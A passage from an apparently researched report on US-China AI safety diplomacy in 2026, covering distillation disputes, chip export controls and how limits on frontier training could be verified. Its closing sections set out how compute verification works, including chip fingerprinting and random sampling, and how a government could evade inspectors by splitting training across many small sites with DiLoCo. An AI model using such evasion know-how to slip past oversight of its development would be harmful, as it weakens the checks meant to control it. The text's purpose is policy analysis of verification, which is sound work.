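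That commitment would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is less specific. It reports that Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military operations. The two governments may understand the commitment differently. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector who sees a person approve an attack cannot tell whether that person had time to question the AI's recommendation.

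In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would come closer to safety coordination than anything they agreed in 2026, because both governments would change what developers do. Trump has been reluctant, however, and said in September he did not want the United States to lose its lead because of new guardrails. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

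### Distillation and trust

On 8 September 2026, less than three weeks before the incident channel was announced, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's account of the advisory. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

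In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders cannot easily determine how much distillation contributed, because a developer that distils a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms is unlikely to publish the data.

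American officials who think China copies whatever it can see will hesitate to share tests or incident logs, and Chinese officials may suspect that safety is an excuse to restrict a competitor. Closed developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts, but both measures also make it harder for honest outsiders to study the model.

Distillation also matters for any future limit on training. A developer that trains a model on a stronger model's answers can reach a given level of ability with less computing power than the stronger model's developer needed. Governments that base a limit only on computing power would then underestimate what the resulting model can do.

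### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China partly to preserve its lead. The controls may have slowed Chinese developers, but they also make it harder for American officials to present safety rules as neutral. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side wanted to discuss the controls and the American side did not. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides did not discuss chip controls at their May 2026 summit.

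American policy has also changed direction. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* records that the United States had eased some controls, including on Nvidia's H200 chip. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports warm relations between the two presidents but no solution to the dispute over chips.

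The United States could offer China chips in return for safety commitments. Critics object that the United States would be giving up a lasting advantage for promises it cannot check, and that China could keep the chips even if it later broke its word. Better verification would partly answer these objections. For example, the United States could release the chips in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was complying.

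Chip export controls both help and hinder verification. They limit who has the most advanced chips and give American officials a reason to track them, but they also encourage China to make its own. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build a domestic supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Once China can produce enough good chips, foreign officials will no longer be able to count its supply by tracking exports.

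### Why computing power is easier to check than weights

Downloading a model does not give anyone the equipment to train a much stronger one, so governments might be able to limit the training of new frontier models even though older ones circulate freely.

The equipment is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a closed model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) a developer would need

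5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips

With cooling and other equipment, these chips would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can detect such a site, and electricity companies know about it. Only a few companies can make chips of this quality, so governments could also record where each chip goes.

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is doing with it. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to find out without copying the model:

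1. Each chip occasionally saves a short digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows that these fingerprints match the declared run, and a trusted computer repeats small parts of the training to check the record.

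Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips worked on a forbidden run, and each sampled chip would reveal it, the chance of finding at least one among k random chips is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of declared chips were being used to break the rules, inspectors who checked a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. They would also need reliable records of chip production and sales, because sampling cannot find chips that a government never declared.

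Bucknall and colleagues warn that secure hardware for such checks is at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering. They suggest adding other methods, such as spot checks of chip shipments. Two governments could start with declared data centres and a small joint experiment, much as American and Soviet scientists tested their instruments before the treaty took effect.

Even a verified limit would have the same weaknesses as the one proposed for MAGIC. People could still fine-tune published models, and governments would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved.

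### Could developers hide training across many sites?

Inspectors look for large data centres because training normally requires thousands of chips to exchange information constantly. Each chip uses some of the data to calculate how the weights should change, and the chips combine these changes after every step. An ordinary internet connection would be far too slow for this. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sending that much at one gigabit per second takes 19 minutes, while a training step may take only seconds.

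DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Every site starts with the same model and trains its own copy on different data, for example for 500 steps. Each site then calculates how far its weights have moved, and the sites average these changes. In simplified form, with k sites,

new weights = old weights + r × (sum of the sites' changes) / k

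where r sets how strongly the average counts. If r is 1, the new model is just the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which strengthens changes that keep pointing in the same direction from one round to the next. All sites then continue from the new weights.

If each step took ten seconds, 500 steps would take 83 minutes, so a 19-minute exchange would be tolerable. Later methods also compress the changes before sending them. In the original experiments, training across eight sites worked about as well as ordinary training and required 500 times less communication, but the models had at most 400 million parameters.

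Others have since trained much larger models this way. The computation estimates in the table use the standard formula of six operations per parameter per training token, except for the Grok 4 figure, which comes from Epoch AI.

| Model | Where its developers trained it | Parameters | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (November 2024) | Sites on three continents | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | About 1/8,300 |
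| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Volunteers' machines connected over the internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 1/1,050 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Large data centres | Not public | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

Covenant-72B was the largest internet training run when it came out, but it used about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4, a frontier model released eight months earlier. The newest frontier models have probably used more than Grok 4. Computation grew about eightfold in the 16 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. Epoch AI has estimated that computation for frontier models grows four to five times a year, which is roughly the same rate, so these two runs give no sign that internet training is catching up.

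A government would have much better equipment than volunteers. If it split the 145,000 chips from the earlier calculation among 100 sites, each would have 1,450 chips, draw about 2 megawatts, and so resemble an ordinary small data centre. Nobody has shown that DiLoCo works well with so many sites at this scale, and training tends to become less efficient as sites are added, but a government might accept wasting some computing power.

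A government that spread its chips across many sites would still have to buy or make 145,000 of them, install them and keep thousands of people quiet about the project. Inspectors relying on satellite pictures could miss it, but with a good record of chip sales they would notice that a very large number of chips were missing. An agreement would therefore have to count all the computing power under one organisation's control, wherever it is, and cover fairly small data centres too.

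Training smaller models is already easy to hide. At the same rate, about 140 H100 chips running for 100 days could match the computation used to train Covenant-72B, and many universities and companies have that many chips. Governments have a reasonable chance of verifying limits on the largest training runs, but almost no chance with runs that small.
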